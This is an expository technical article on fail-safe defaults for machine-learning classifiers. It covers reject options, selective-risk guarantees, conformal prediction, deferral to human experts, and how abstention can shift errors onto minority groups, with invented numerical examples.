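# Fail-safe defaults for machine-learning decision systems

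## What failing safely means, and why learned models make it harder

A fail-safe default is the action that designers choose in advance for a system to take when it cannot do its normal job, so that the failure does little harm. The idea is older than computing. A boiler has a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, and a train has a dead man's switch, which stops the train if the driver lets go.

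Machine-learning systems need such defaults too. They learn from past examples to decide new cases, such as whether a scan is normal, a claim is genuine, or a post may stay up. Sometimes the model has no usable answer because the image is blurred or the case looks doubtful. What the whole system does with the case then is its default action. Engineers call it abstention when the model withholds its prediction, and deferral when the case then passes to a named person or another system.

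### Safe for whom

An electric door lock shows why choosing a default is hard. If the lock unlocks when the power fails, people inside can escape a fire, but a thief can walk in. If it stays locked, the property is secure, but someone may be stuck on the wrong side. The trade calls the first kind "fail safe" and the second "fail secure", according to iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure* (2012), a guide for people who specify door hardware.

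On real doors, the two labels describe only the outside, and most electric locks of either kind let a person inside turn the lever and leave. The magnetic lock is an exception. It holds the door with an electromagnet and has no latch for a lever to draw back, so manufacturers make it only in the version that opens without power. Stairwell doors are another special case, since people fleeing down a stair may need to get back onto a floor. The 2024 edition of the International Building Code, a model code, requires electric locks on those doors to open when their power fails. On a fire door, however, an electric strike, the powered catch in the door frame, must hold the latch without power, because keeping the door shut against the fire protects people. Greene, in *Fail safe vs. fail secure*, concludes that the choice for a given door depends more on security than on life safety, because people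 can usually get out either way.

So a claim that a system fails safely is incomplete unless it specifies who is protected and from what. The term "fail-safe" is also ambiguous in computer security. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives it two meanings. In one, the system keeps its secure state when it fails, even if the failure damages something. In the other, it prevents damage to data, property and life, even if the failure lets an intruder in. Shirey calls these "opposing design alternatives" and tells writers of Internet documents not to use the term without defining it. The terms "fail-closed" and "fail-open" avoid this ambiguity. A fail-closed system withholds permission when it fails, and a fail-open system grants it.

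### Refusing by default

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at MIT, published eight design principles for computers that many people share, where each user should have access to some files and not others. One principle, "fail-safe defaults", tells designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion. They credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. Nobody can access anything until some positive condition for access holds, an arrangement that security engineers now call default-deny. "Fail-safe" here means fail-closed, whereas locksmiths use it for locks that open when they fail.

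Saltzer and Schroeder argued for refusing access by default because mistakes are then easier to notice. Suppose a programmer lists the people who may open a file and leaves somebody out. That person is refused access and complains, and the programmer corrects the list. If the list instead names the people who may *not* open the file, anyone left out by mistake can read it, and normal use of the system won't reveal the error. Saltzer and Schroeder added that the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and that those objects are safer if access is refused by default.

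This is a good argument for shared computers, but it depends on the person wrongly refused noticing the refusal, recognising it as a mistake and reaching somebody who can correct it. A colleague in the same office can do all of that, but a job applicant rejected by a screening program may never learn that a program was involved, and a sick claimant who mistakes the computer's answer for the law may drop the claim.

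In lending, the argument is reversed, because mistaken approvals are easier to detect than mistaken refusals. A bank learns that it wrongly approved a loan when the borrower stops paying, but a loan it refused has no repayment record to show that the refusal was wrong. A bank that refuses in doubtful cases will therefore accumulate errors that nobody counts. This exception is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's view of their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They also counted it as a security violation when an intruder stops a legitimate user from accessing data.

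### Carrying on after a fault

Failing open or closed determines whether a system allows or blocks an action when it fails. For many machines, the question is instead whether they can stop at all. A car on a motorway, for example, cannot just switch off its steering. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed how engineers use terms for failure, found definitions that overlapped and sometimes conflicted, and proposed a stricter set.

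They start with the safe state, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For any combination of faults *f*, they then define *o(f)*, which equals 1 if the system stays in a safe state and still does its job, 0 if it stays in a safe state but stops doing its job, and −1 otherwise. When *o(f)* is 1, they compare the performance still available with the nominal performance, which is what a fault-free system should deliver. The table lists their terms alongside the two about permission.

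| Term | What the system does on failure | Physical example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed | Withholds permission | Electric strike on a fire door, latched without power |
| Fail-open | Grants permission | Magnetic lock, released without power |
| Fail-safe | Stops its function and stays in a safe state (*o* = 0) | Train halted by a dead man's switch |
| Fail-degraded | Keeps working below nominal performance, in a safe state (*o* = 1) | Limp-home mode, in which a car with an engine fault continues at reduced speed |
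| Fail-operational | Keeps working at nominal performance or better, in a safe state (*o* = 1) | Steering with two motors, either of them strong enough alone |

Other engineers use "fail-operational" more loosely, for any system that keeps working at reduced capacity. The stricter usage has the advantage of making clear whether the surrounding systems need to adapt.

The steering example also shows that a label applies to only one level of a system. If motor A develops a fault and a safeguard forces it to zero torque, motor A has failed safely, but the steering as a whole may not have. If motor B can supply the full required torque, the steering is fail-operational. If B can supply less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Without motor B, the same shutdown would leave the car with no steering.

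A model that abstains is like motor A. One part fails in an orderly way by withholding its prediction, and whether that is safe depends on whether anything behind the model can take over the work. Stolte and colleagues point out that even the minimal risk condition, the stopped state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot finish its trip, is not necessarily a safe state.

### When nothing has broken

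All of these terms presuppose a fault. When a fuse blows, the lights go out and something has clearly failed. Stolte and colleagues tie each regime to a specific combination of faults, and they assume that a fault-free system can always stay in a safe state.

A learned model undermines that starting point. A classifier, a model that assigns each case to a category, can label a malignant tumour harmless while every chip and every line of code works as intended. The taxonomy first sorts systems by whether a fault is present, so it would class this one as operational. Such cases are outside its scope, because Stolte and colleagues say that their regimes assume a sufficient specification and a full account of the technology's limitations. Car makers have a separate standard for hazards that arise when those assumptions don't hold, and with learned models these hazards are most of the problem.

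The system therefore needs some other sign that the model cannot handle a case reliably. The usual sign is the confidence score, a number the model produces with each prediction. The system accepts the prediction only if the score meets a threshold. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) places this practice within four established strategies of safety engineering: removing the hazard, building in a margin, "safe fail", and procedures such as audits and training. Safe fail includes the reject option, in which the model reports that it cannot give a reliable prediction and gives none. A person then typically examines the case and decides.

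Varshney warns that a case's distance from a classifier's boundary between categories, which engineers commonly read as confidence, can be misleading where there are no training cases. Where training cases are plentiful, the boundary runs through the region where the categories overlap, so a case close to it really is ambiguous. In regions without training cases, the boundary's position reflects only the model's inductive bias, the built-in assumptions it uses to generalize beyond its training data, so Varshney calls distance from it "fairly meaningless".

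In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the score for the positive category is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where *z* grows with distance from the boundary on the positive side. The score is 0.5 on the boundary, 0.88 at *z* = 2 and above 0.99 at *z* = 6. The formula does not include how many training cases were nearby, so a patient unlike anybody in the training data can land at *z* = 6 merely because of one extreme measurement. A reject option with a threshold of 0.95 would accept that prediction, although it would reject borderline cases.

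Varshney's remedy is to send every case with a rare combination of features to a person, whatever its score. This is sensible but hard to apply literally, because a record with fifty fields is nearly always unusual in some combination of them. Somebody has to decide which kinds of rarity count. Manual review also takes time, and Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) note in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that it suits only decisions that can wait. For decisions made in milliseconds, the remaining option is something like the dead man's switch, which stops operations in a reasonable manner.

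Confidence scores are likely to be least dependable in the uses where people most need them. A web portal choosing its top news story can learn from billions of data points, and a poor choice does little harm. In medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, Varshney observes, the training data are more often unrepresentative and the system makes fewer predictions. These uses also raise the question of whom to protect. In Varshney's loan example, the applicant wants approval regardless, the lender wants to approve only those likely to repay, and society wants equitable treatment. The loss function, the formula for error that training minimises, normally reflects the lender's view.

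### Measuring a model that may abstain

In this invented example, a hospital runs 1,000 X-rays through a classifier, and 100 of them show a fracture. The classifier gives each image *x* a confidence score *s(x)*. It answers when *s(x)* ≥ *τ*, where *τ* is a threshold, and abstains otherwise. It answers on 800 images, 60 of which show fractures. It misses 6 of those fractures and reports a fracture in 34 images that have none.

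Coverage is the share of cases on which the model gives a prediction, P(*s(X)* ≥ *τ*), here 80%. Selective risk is the error rate on those cases, P(prediction wrong | *s(X)* ≥ *τ*), here 40 errors in 800, or 5%. The 6 missed fractures are false negatives, real conditions that the model did not report. The other 34 errors are false positives, reports of a condition that is absent.

Selective risk counts the two kinds of error equally. If all 40 errors had been missed fractures, it would still be 5%, but the model would have missed two thirds of the fractures among the images it answered. Selective risk also excludes the 200 images on which the model abstained. In this example, 40 of those images show fractures, or one in five, compared with fewer than one in thirteen of the rest. Raising *τ* lowers coverage and, if the scores rank cases well, lowers selective risk too. How far to raise it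 depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention.

Thresholds are easier to interpret when the scores are calibrated, meaning that a score matches the share of predictions that are correct. For example, about 90% of predictions with a score of 0.9 should be right. But calibration describes an average, so it can hide low accuracy on rare cases. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with a score of 0.9, of which 950 concern common cases and 50 concern rare ones. If it is right on 880 of the common cases and 20 of the rare ones, its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches the score, but its accuracy on the rare cases is only 40%.

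A model can also lose its calibration under distribution shift, when the data it receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. This can happen when the hospital buys a new X-ray machine or starts to serve an older population. Scores that were calibrated for the old images may not be calibrated for the new ones. Statistical methods can correct for shift, but Varshney notes that they are unavailable when nobody can know the distribution of the new cases.

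### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns part of this into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. Providers must also enable them to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way providers may achieve robustness. Neither article defines a safe state or specifies for whom it must be safe. A stop button also helps only after a person has noticed that something is wrong, and a confident error makes that hard to notice.

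These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. Under the amended text, which the European Union published that month, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions on welfare benefits and credit. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay leaves time for standards that will set out how providers can comply.

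The rules apply to high-risk systems already in use before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a private lender could keep running an unchanged older credit model without meeting either article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### Four questions for every case

Neither the engineering terms nor the legal ones settle whether a particular default does any good. That takes evidence about the particular system, and four questions direct the search for it:

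1. **What triggers the default?** It may be a low score, an unreadable input, a missing document or a broken part. A confident error triggers nothing.
2. **What happens next?** The case may go to a person, wait in a queue, or end in a refusal or an approval. If it goes to a person, that person needs the time and the information to decide it.
3. **Who bears the cost?** The organisation that chose the default is often not the one that pays for it, and the person who does pay may have no way to complain.
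4. **Did measured harm fall, or did it move elsewhere?** A lower error rate on the cases a model answers is compatible with more harm among those it passed on, so the count has to include both.

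## When a model should abstain

Someone has to choose the confidence threshold below which a model abstains. Much of the mathematics of that choice goes back to machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) considered a machine whose reading head turned each character into a noisy electrical signal. The machine used that signal either to name the character or to reject it. Chow assigned weights to the various errors, to rejection and to correct recognition, and worked out which decisions would minimize the expected total.

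### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct reading has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *d*. For a given signal, let *m* be the probability of the most likely character. If the machine outputs that character, its expected loss is the probability that it is wrong, 1 − *m*. Rejecting therefore has a lower expected loss when *d* < 1 − *m*, or equivalently when *m* < 1 − *d*.

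If abstaining is a tenth as bad as making an error, the model should abstain whenever its best guess has a probability below 0.9. With only two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so abstaining is never the better choice once it is more than half as bad as an error. With ten digits, the most likely one can have a probability as low as 0.1, so abstaining can be the better choice whenever it is less than 0.9 times as bad as an error.

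In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that the error rate of a system that rejects uncertain cases follows from its pattern of rejections. Each accepted case adds one minus its top probability to the expected number of errors. If a classifier accepts 800 images with an average top probability of 0.95, it should make about 800 × 0.05 = 40 errors. An operator can calculate this before anyone checks the answers.

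*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018) set a separate threshold for each region of the data, which helped simple classifiers more than advanced ones.

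### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The short form of Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every error, which is rarely reasonable in medicine. In this invented example, missing a disease has a loss of 20, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of 0.5. If the patient has the disease with probability *p*, the expected loss is 20*p* for clearing the patient and 1 − *p* for flagging them.

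The model should clear patients when *p* < 0.025, because clearing then has a lower expected loss than abstaining (20*p* < 0.5). It should flag patients when *p* > 0.5, because flagging then has a lower expected loss than abstaining (1 − *p* < 0.5). Between those values it should abstain. It should therefore abstain on a patient with a 4% chance of disease, even though it assigns a 96% probability to the patient being healthy.

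The band depends heavily on the cost of abstaining:

| Cost of abstaining | Clear below | Flag above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| 20/21 (about 0.95) or more | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The last row comes from the point where clearing and flagging have the same expected loss, 20*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/21. Either answer then has an expected loss of 20/21, and at every other value of *p* the better answer has a smaller one. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice if its expected loss is more than 20/21.

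The model is the same in all four rows, but what happens after it abstains differs. If a radiologist reads the scan the same afternoon, an abstention takes a few minutes of a specialist's time. If the patient instead gets a letter asking them to come back in six weeks, some patients will get worse while they wait and others won't return. A hospital that loses half its radiologists should therefore reconsider its thresholds even if the software hasn't changed. A vendor who sets the threshold before shipping the software cannot know the right value, because it depends on the customer's staffing.

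### Choosing an error rate instead of a cost

Fischer and colleagues object that Chow's approach needs known, constant costs, while in real systems the costs are often neither. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) make a similar objection in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, giving the example of how hard it would be to set a cost for disengaging an autopilot. In their method, the user sets a limit on the selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases the model answers. The method then maximises coverage, the share of cases answered, within that limit.

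Selective risk usually rises with coverage. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out that both extremes are useless in practice, because a model that almost always answers makes too many mistakes and one that hardly ever answers saves nobody any work. Engineers plot selective risk against coverage for every threshold and look for an acceptable point on the curve.

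The quality of the curve depends on how well the confidence score ranks the cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was the network's highest output for any category. The second measured how much the network's output varied over repeated runs with random parts switched off. When the network answered 60% of the images, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

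The scores only need to rank answers well by how likely they are to be correct. They need not be calibrated, because the user finds the threshold by checking answers on labelled cases. This is an advantage over Chow's rule, which compares the score directly with a penalty and so needs it to be a true probability.

Selective risk does not distinguish misses from false alarms, so in the medical example a rate of 2% is twenty times as harmful if all the errors are misses as it is if they are all false alarms. Geifman and El-Yaniv leave separate control of the two kinds of error for future work. A user who chooses 2% over 5% is still judging that the avoided errors are worth the extra abstentions, even if nobody writes that judgement down.

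### A threshold with a guarantee

An engineer could try many thresholds on a few hundred labelled cases and pick one with an observed error rate of 2%. But that figure may be partly luck, and the more thresholds the engineer tries, the likelier a lucky one becomes. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. It starts with a trained classifier, a confidence score and a separate sample of *m* labelled cases. The user chooses a target error rate *r*\* and a small probability *δ* that the guarantee fails. The method then works as follows:

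1. Sort the sample by confidence, and use the score of a case in the middle as a trial threshold.
2. Count the cases that the threshold accepts, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*.
3. Find the error rate *b* at which a result this good would be very unlikely. This means solving ∑ C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = *δ*′, where the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *k*. The left side is the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer in *n* cases if the true rate is *b*.
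4. If *b* is below *r*\*, lower the threshold so that the model answers more cases. Otherwise raise it. Then repeat with half of the remaining range.

The search takes about log₂ *m* rounds. Each round adds a chance of being misled by luck, so the method divides *δ* by the number of rounds to get *δ*′. With 25,000 labelled cases and *δ* = 0.001, there are 15 rounds and *δ*′ is about 0.00007. Even if the model makes no errors on the cases it accepts, it must then accept at least 476 of them for *b* to fall below 2%. A clinic with 300 labelled scans could not get this guarantee with any model.

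On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate of at most 2%, to be met with 99.9% probability. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, met the target while answering 59% of the test images, with an observed error rate of 1.9%. An older network, VGG-16, answered 54%. These figures are now dated, and they come from a lenient test that counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses. When only the best guess counted, ResNet-50 could answer only 26% of the images at the same target.

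Coverage also depends on how hard the task is. With a target error rate of 2%, similar networks classified 85% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, but only 21% in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. The guarantee held in both cases, so a buyer who sees only the guaranteed error rate would not learn that one system abstains on nearly four fifths of the images.

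The method adds a threshold to a classifier already trained to answer every case. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) instead trained the classifier and the rejection together, and reported a consistently better trade-off between risk and coverage. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that joint training can help because a classifier that does not have to answer certain cases can ignore them in training and fit the others better. But engineers cannot reuse an existing model this way and must design a training method for the purpose.

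### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches error guarantees to almost any model by having it give a set of possible labels instead of a single one. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) turn it into a rule for when a model that chooses between two labels, such as "fracture" and "no fracture", should abstain.

The user chooses a significance level *ε*, say 0.05, and a measure of how strange a case looks with a given label, such as its distance to the nearest known case with that label. The program gives the new image each label in turn and compares its strangeness with that of the cases in a calibration set, which are labelled cases not used in training. To get the label's p-value, the program counts the calibration cases that are at least as strange as the image, adds one, and divides by the size of the calibration set plus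 one. Labels with a p-value above *ε* go into the prediction set.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 images. If 2 of them are at least as strange as the new image with the label "fracture", that label gets a p-value of 3/100, which is too low to include it in the prediction set. If 40 are at least as strange as the new image with the label "no fracture", that label gets a p-value of 41/100 and is included. The model answers "no fracture" because it is the only label in the prediction set. If the prediction set contains both labels or neither, the model abstains.

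Conformal prediction guarantees that the set omits the true label with probability *ε* at most, and exactly *ε* in a version that breaks ties at random. But the patient whose image gets an answer needs a different number, the error rate among sets with one label. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive it in a few steps. A set with both labels is never wrong, and an empty set is always wrong. If P(*E*) is the probability of an empty set, P(*S*) the probability of a single label and *σ* the error rate among single labels, then *ε* = P(*E*) + *σ*P(*S*), and so

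*σ* = (*ε* − P(*E*)) / P(*S*).

Suppose a program processes 1,000 images with *ε* = 0.05 and returns 10 empty sets, 700 single labels and 290 double ones. About 50 sets should be wrong, including all 10 empty ones. That leaves about 40 errors among the 700 single-label sets, or about 5.7%. This rate is higher than the 5% the user chose because the double sets are all correct but uninformative. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that earlier papers used conflicting formulas for this rate.

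A finite calibration set requires a further correction. To guarantee with probability 1 − *δ* that the sets' error rate is at most *ε*, the user must run the method at the stricter level *ε* − √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*h*), where *h* is the size of the calibration set. With 500 calibration cases and *δ* = 0.05, the correction is about 5.5 percentage points, so the user must run the method at 4.5% to guarantee 10% and cannot guarantee 5%. With 10,000 cases, the correction shrinks to 1.2 points.

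The method also cannot reach every coverage a user might want. In one illustration, on a dataset of chemicals labelled by whether they biodegrade, a simple nearest-neighbour version gave a single label for at most about 40% of cases, whatever level the user chose, and abstained on the rest.

### What both guarantees assume

Geifman and El-Yaniv assume that the labelled sample and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Conformal prediction requires a slightly weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. In practice, both assumptions require future cases to resemble the calibration cases.

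A new X-ray machine can break the error-rate guarantee. Suppose the model is still wrong on 2% of the old machine's images that it answers, but a tenth of its answers now concern images from the new machine, and 20% of those are wrong. The overall error rate rises to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, nearly double what the hospital was promised. Coverage might not change, in which case the hospital's dashboard would look the same.

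The conformal formula can mislead in this situation. It lets a user estimate the error rate without true labels, from the number of images, *ε* and the counts of empty and single sets, but the value of *ε* is an assumption. If strange images from the new machine raise the number of empty sets from 10 to 45 and leave 665 single labels, the formula gives (50 − 45)/665, or 0.8%. The estimate therefore falls just when the model is given unfamiliar images. With more than 50 empty sets, it would be negative, which would at least show that something was wrong.

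Both guarantees are also averages over the cases the model answers, so errors can still concentrate in particular groups of people. Neither guarantee limits the harm to people whose cases the model abstains from deciding.

### Deferring to somebody who also makes mistakes

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to every rejection. When a rejected case goes to a person, the penalty should include the person's expected errors. The system should therefore hand a case over when the person's expected loss from errors plus the cost of the review is lower than the model's expected loss from errors.

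In the medical example, suppose that a review costs 0.2 and that the reviewer misses 10% of diseased patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. Deferring then has an expected cost of 0.2 + 20 × 0.1*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), or 0.25 + 1.95*p*. Clearing the patient has an expected cost of 20*p* and flagging has one of 1 − *p*, so the model should defer when *p* is between about 0.014 and 0.25. If the reviewer is exhausted and misses 40% of diseased patients, this range shrinks to between about 0.021 and 0.084. The model should then flag a patient with a 15% chance of disease itself, although it should have deferred to the more careful reviewer.

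A model should sometimes answer although it is unsure, because the person who would decide instead may do worse. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is poor at detecting a kind of melanoma without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain prediction. The same holds if the doctor is more biased than the model against some group of patients. Madras and colleagues also prove that Chow's rule is a special case of their own, which applies when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

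*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the rule for when all errors are equally serious. For a given case, let *m* again be the probability of the most likely class and *q* the probability that the expert is right. The system should defer when *m* ≤ *q*, or when *m* ≤ *q* − *c* if a review carries a penalty *c*. The model's confidence therefore matters only relative to the expert's likely accuracy on the same case.

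The rule treats each case separately and assumes that a reviewer is available. It also assumes that the reviewer's accuracy is fixed, though people may read a scan differently once they know that a model abstained.

### Learning when to defer

Engineers don't know *q* for every patient, so a program has to estimate it from data. Madras and colleagues train a model with two outputs, a prediction and a decision whether to pass. During training, the model incurs the loss on its own prediction if it predicts and the loss on the human's decision if it passes, so it learns to pass where the human tends to do better. In a simpler version, engineers fit two thresholds to an existing model's score, and the model passes when the score falls between them, as in the medical example.

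Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more class. A classifier for fractures would have three outputs, "fracture", "no fracture" and "defer". The training loss always rewards a high output for the true label, and it also rewards a high output for "defer" when the expert got the case right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the trained outputs are P(class)/(1 + *q*) for each class and *q*/(1 + *q*) for deferral, where *q* is the probability that the expert is right. If the class probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert is right 90% of the time, the outputs are 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. The largest is "defer", as the rule requires.

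Training a classifier together with the deferral decision can work better than training it as usual, training a second model to estimate the expert's accuracy, and comparing the two. Mozannar and Sontag show this with an artificial example in which the expert classifies a majority group perfectly and a simple classifier could handle the minority group well. A classifier trained on everybody does badly on both groups. If it is trained together with the deferral decision, it can defer to the expert on the majority and fit only the minority. The example depends on a classifier too simple to fit both groups, so the benefit should be smaller for a large model with plenty of data.

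Both methods need records that give each case's features, the true answer and the human's decision. Without the human's decisions, a program cannot learn where people go wrong. Mozannar and Sontag consider it reasonable to expect such records, but many organisations will struggle to produce them. The true answer must come from a source other than the human's decision, such as a biopsy or a later diagnosis. If a hospital records its radiologist's opinion as the true answer, the radiologist is always right by definition and the system learns to defer every case. The records must also include human decisions on easy cases, which people stop seeing once the model handles them.

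The experiments reflect this shortage. Madras and colleagues said real decision data was hard to obtain, so they simulated accurate, strongly biased and inconsistent decision-makers. Their deferring models made the whole system more accurate or fairer, but they tested the models only with these simulated decision-makers. Mozannar and Sontag used some real human labels for small everyday images, but simulated the experts for their chest X-rays. The shortage is still a research topic. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper on how to train such systems when some of the expert decisions are missing.

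### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. In "ambiguity rejection", the model cannot separate the classes in some region of the data, either because the classes overlap there or because the model is too simple to draw the boundary. In "novelty rejection", the case differs too much from anything in the training data.

The right next step after a model abstains depends on why it was uncertain. If a blurred hairline on an X-ray could be a fracture or a shadow, a person looking at the same image may do no better than the model, and the patient needs another X-ray from a different angle. If the image shows a metal implant of a kind that wasn't in the training data, a radiologist may find it easy to read. More training data would fix the second problem, but it wouldn't fix the first where fractures and shadows look the same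 in the image.

Most ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression and standard neural networks, can detect only ambiguity, because they learn how likely each class is for a given case but not how likely the case itself is. Engineers usually reject cases close to the boundary between classes, but Hendrickx and colleagues also describe a system that rejects cases too far from it, because such cases may be unlike anything in the training data.

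A common solution is a separate filter that compares each new case with the training data before classification. The filter works with any classifier, but it cannot learn from the classifier's mistakes. Models of the full data distribution could detect both problems, but they are hard to fit when each case has many features.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues infer the reason for an abstention from the conformal set. An empty set indicates novelty, and a set with both labels indicates ambiguity. This works if the measure of strangeness captures unfamiliarity, as distance to the nearest known case does, but it fails if strangeness is one minus the classifier's probability for the label. With that measure, a case that the classifier puts at 50:50 gets both labels at a low *ε* and an empty set at a high *ε*, though it is equally ambiguous each time. If the classifier gives one label of an unfamiliar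 case a 99% probability, the set usually contains only that label, so the model answers instead of abstaining.

A classifier can be highly confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on. In *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, Gu and Easwaran (2019) trained a classifier to predict from two distance sensors whether a wall-following robot was making a sharp right turn. The training cases covered only a small part of the possible sensor readings. Accuracy was almost 100% on the training cases and 66% on the test cases, yet the classifier remained highly confident in regions where it had no training cases. The example is deliberately simple and uses unrepresentative training data, so the size of the drop does not carry over to other systems.

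One method divides the space of possible readings into boxes, scores each box by how densely the training cases fill it, and rejects new cases that fall in sparse boxes. In experiments with this method, models made more errors on average in boxes with low scores. The method rejects few cases if the training data are representative. After a large shift in the data it would reject many, and whoever handles the rejected cases would have to be ready for them.

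The experiments behind the two guarantees did not test them under shift. Geifman and El-Yaniv randomly split one set of images, using one part to choose the threshold and the other to test it. In 2025 Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues drew their calibration and test cases from the same dataset, which they reshuffled before each run. Both experiments satisfy the assumption of similar cases by design, so their results show that the guarantees hold when that assumption is true. A hospital cannot infer from them how its model will perform on next year's patients.

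The most direct check is for people to review a random sample of the cases that the model answered with confidence. If the promised error rate is 2%, a sample of 500 should contain about 10 errors, and 20 would be a clear sign of trouble. Reviewing only the abstentions would miss these errors. The check takes expert time on cases that the model was supposed to handle without experts, so the system's running costs should include it.

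## Who is left with the errors when a model abstains

A model that abstains on its least certain cases usually makes fewer errors on the rest. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that average accuracy can improve while accuracy declines for some groups of people. They applied the same confidence threshold to everyone and compared the groups as the threshold rose.

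Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, reused three of their datasets. In CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the model predicts whether the person is blond, and the groups differ by gender. In CivilComments, nearly two million comments on news articles, it predicts whether a comment is toxic, and the groups differ by whether the comment mentions Christianity. In CheXpert, about 224,000 chest X-rays, it predicts pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the groups differ by whether the image shows a support device such as a chest tube.

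On CelebA and CivilComments, answering fewer cases could lower recall in the worst-off group. Recall is the share of real positives that the model finds. For blond men in CelebA, it is the share the model labels blond.

Doctors use chest tubes to drain fluid, so the two often appear together in training X-rays, and a model can learn to treat a tube as evidence of fluid. It may then report fluid with high confidence in a patient who has a tube but no fluid. Raising the confidence threshold removes only uncertain answers, so this error remains.

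### Confident errors survive the threshold

Jones and colleagues analysed the problem using the margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative if the prediction is wrong. With two classes, they measure confidence as ½ ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the model's output for the class it predicts. Outputs of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 give confidences of 0, 1.1 and 2.3, so a wrong prediction with an output of 0.99 has a margin of −2.3.

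With a threshold *τ*, the model abstains on every case whose margin lies between −*τ* and *τ*. Raising *τ* widens this range on both sides of zero, so it removes right answers as well as wrong ones. A group's accuracy on the remaining cases rises if it loses a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, and falls if it loses a smaller share.

In this invented example, a model decides 120 cases, 100 from group A and 20 from group B:

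| | Confident, right | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong | Confident, wrong | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on confident cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 93% |
| Group B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 40% | 33% |

If the model abstains when its confidence is low, its overall accuracy rises from 77.5% to 85%. Accuracy for group B falls, because abstaining removes half of the right answers for that group and only a third of the wrong ones. Group B makes up 17% of the cases, but its share of the errors rises from 44% to 62%. The model also answers only 60% of group B's cases, compared with 75% of group A's.

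The threshold reduced the number of errors in group B from 12 to 8 without turning any right answer into a wrong one. Whether the group is better off depends on what happens to the eight people on whose cases the model abstained. If a careful reviewer decides those cases the same day, abstaining has spared four people an error, but if the cases sit in a queue for months, four other people must wait for a correct answer that the model would have given them at once.

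### When accuracy has to fall

Let *F* be the cumulative distribution of a group's margins, so that *F(t)* is the share of margins at or below *t*. The group's accuracy at threshold *τ* is then

*A(τ)* = (1 − *F(τ)*) / (*F(−τ)* + 1 − *F(τ)*).

The theorem of Jones and colleagues applies when the margins are distributed symmetrically around their mean and are "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of *F* is concave to the left of the mean. A normal distribution (the bell curve) satisfies both conditions. Under these conditions, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if the group's accuracy at full coverage is above 50%, and falls steadily if it is below 50%.

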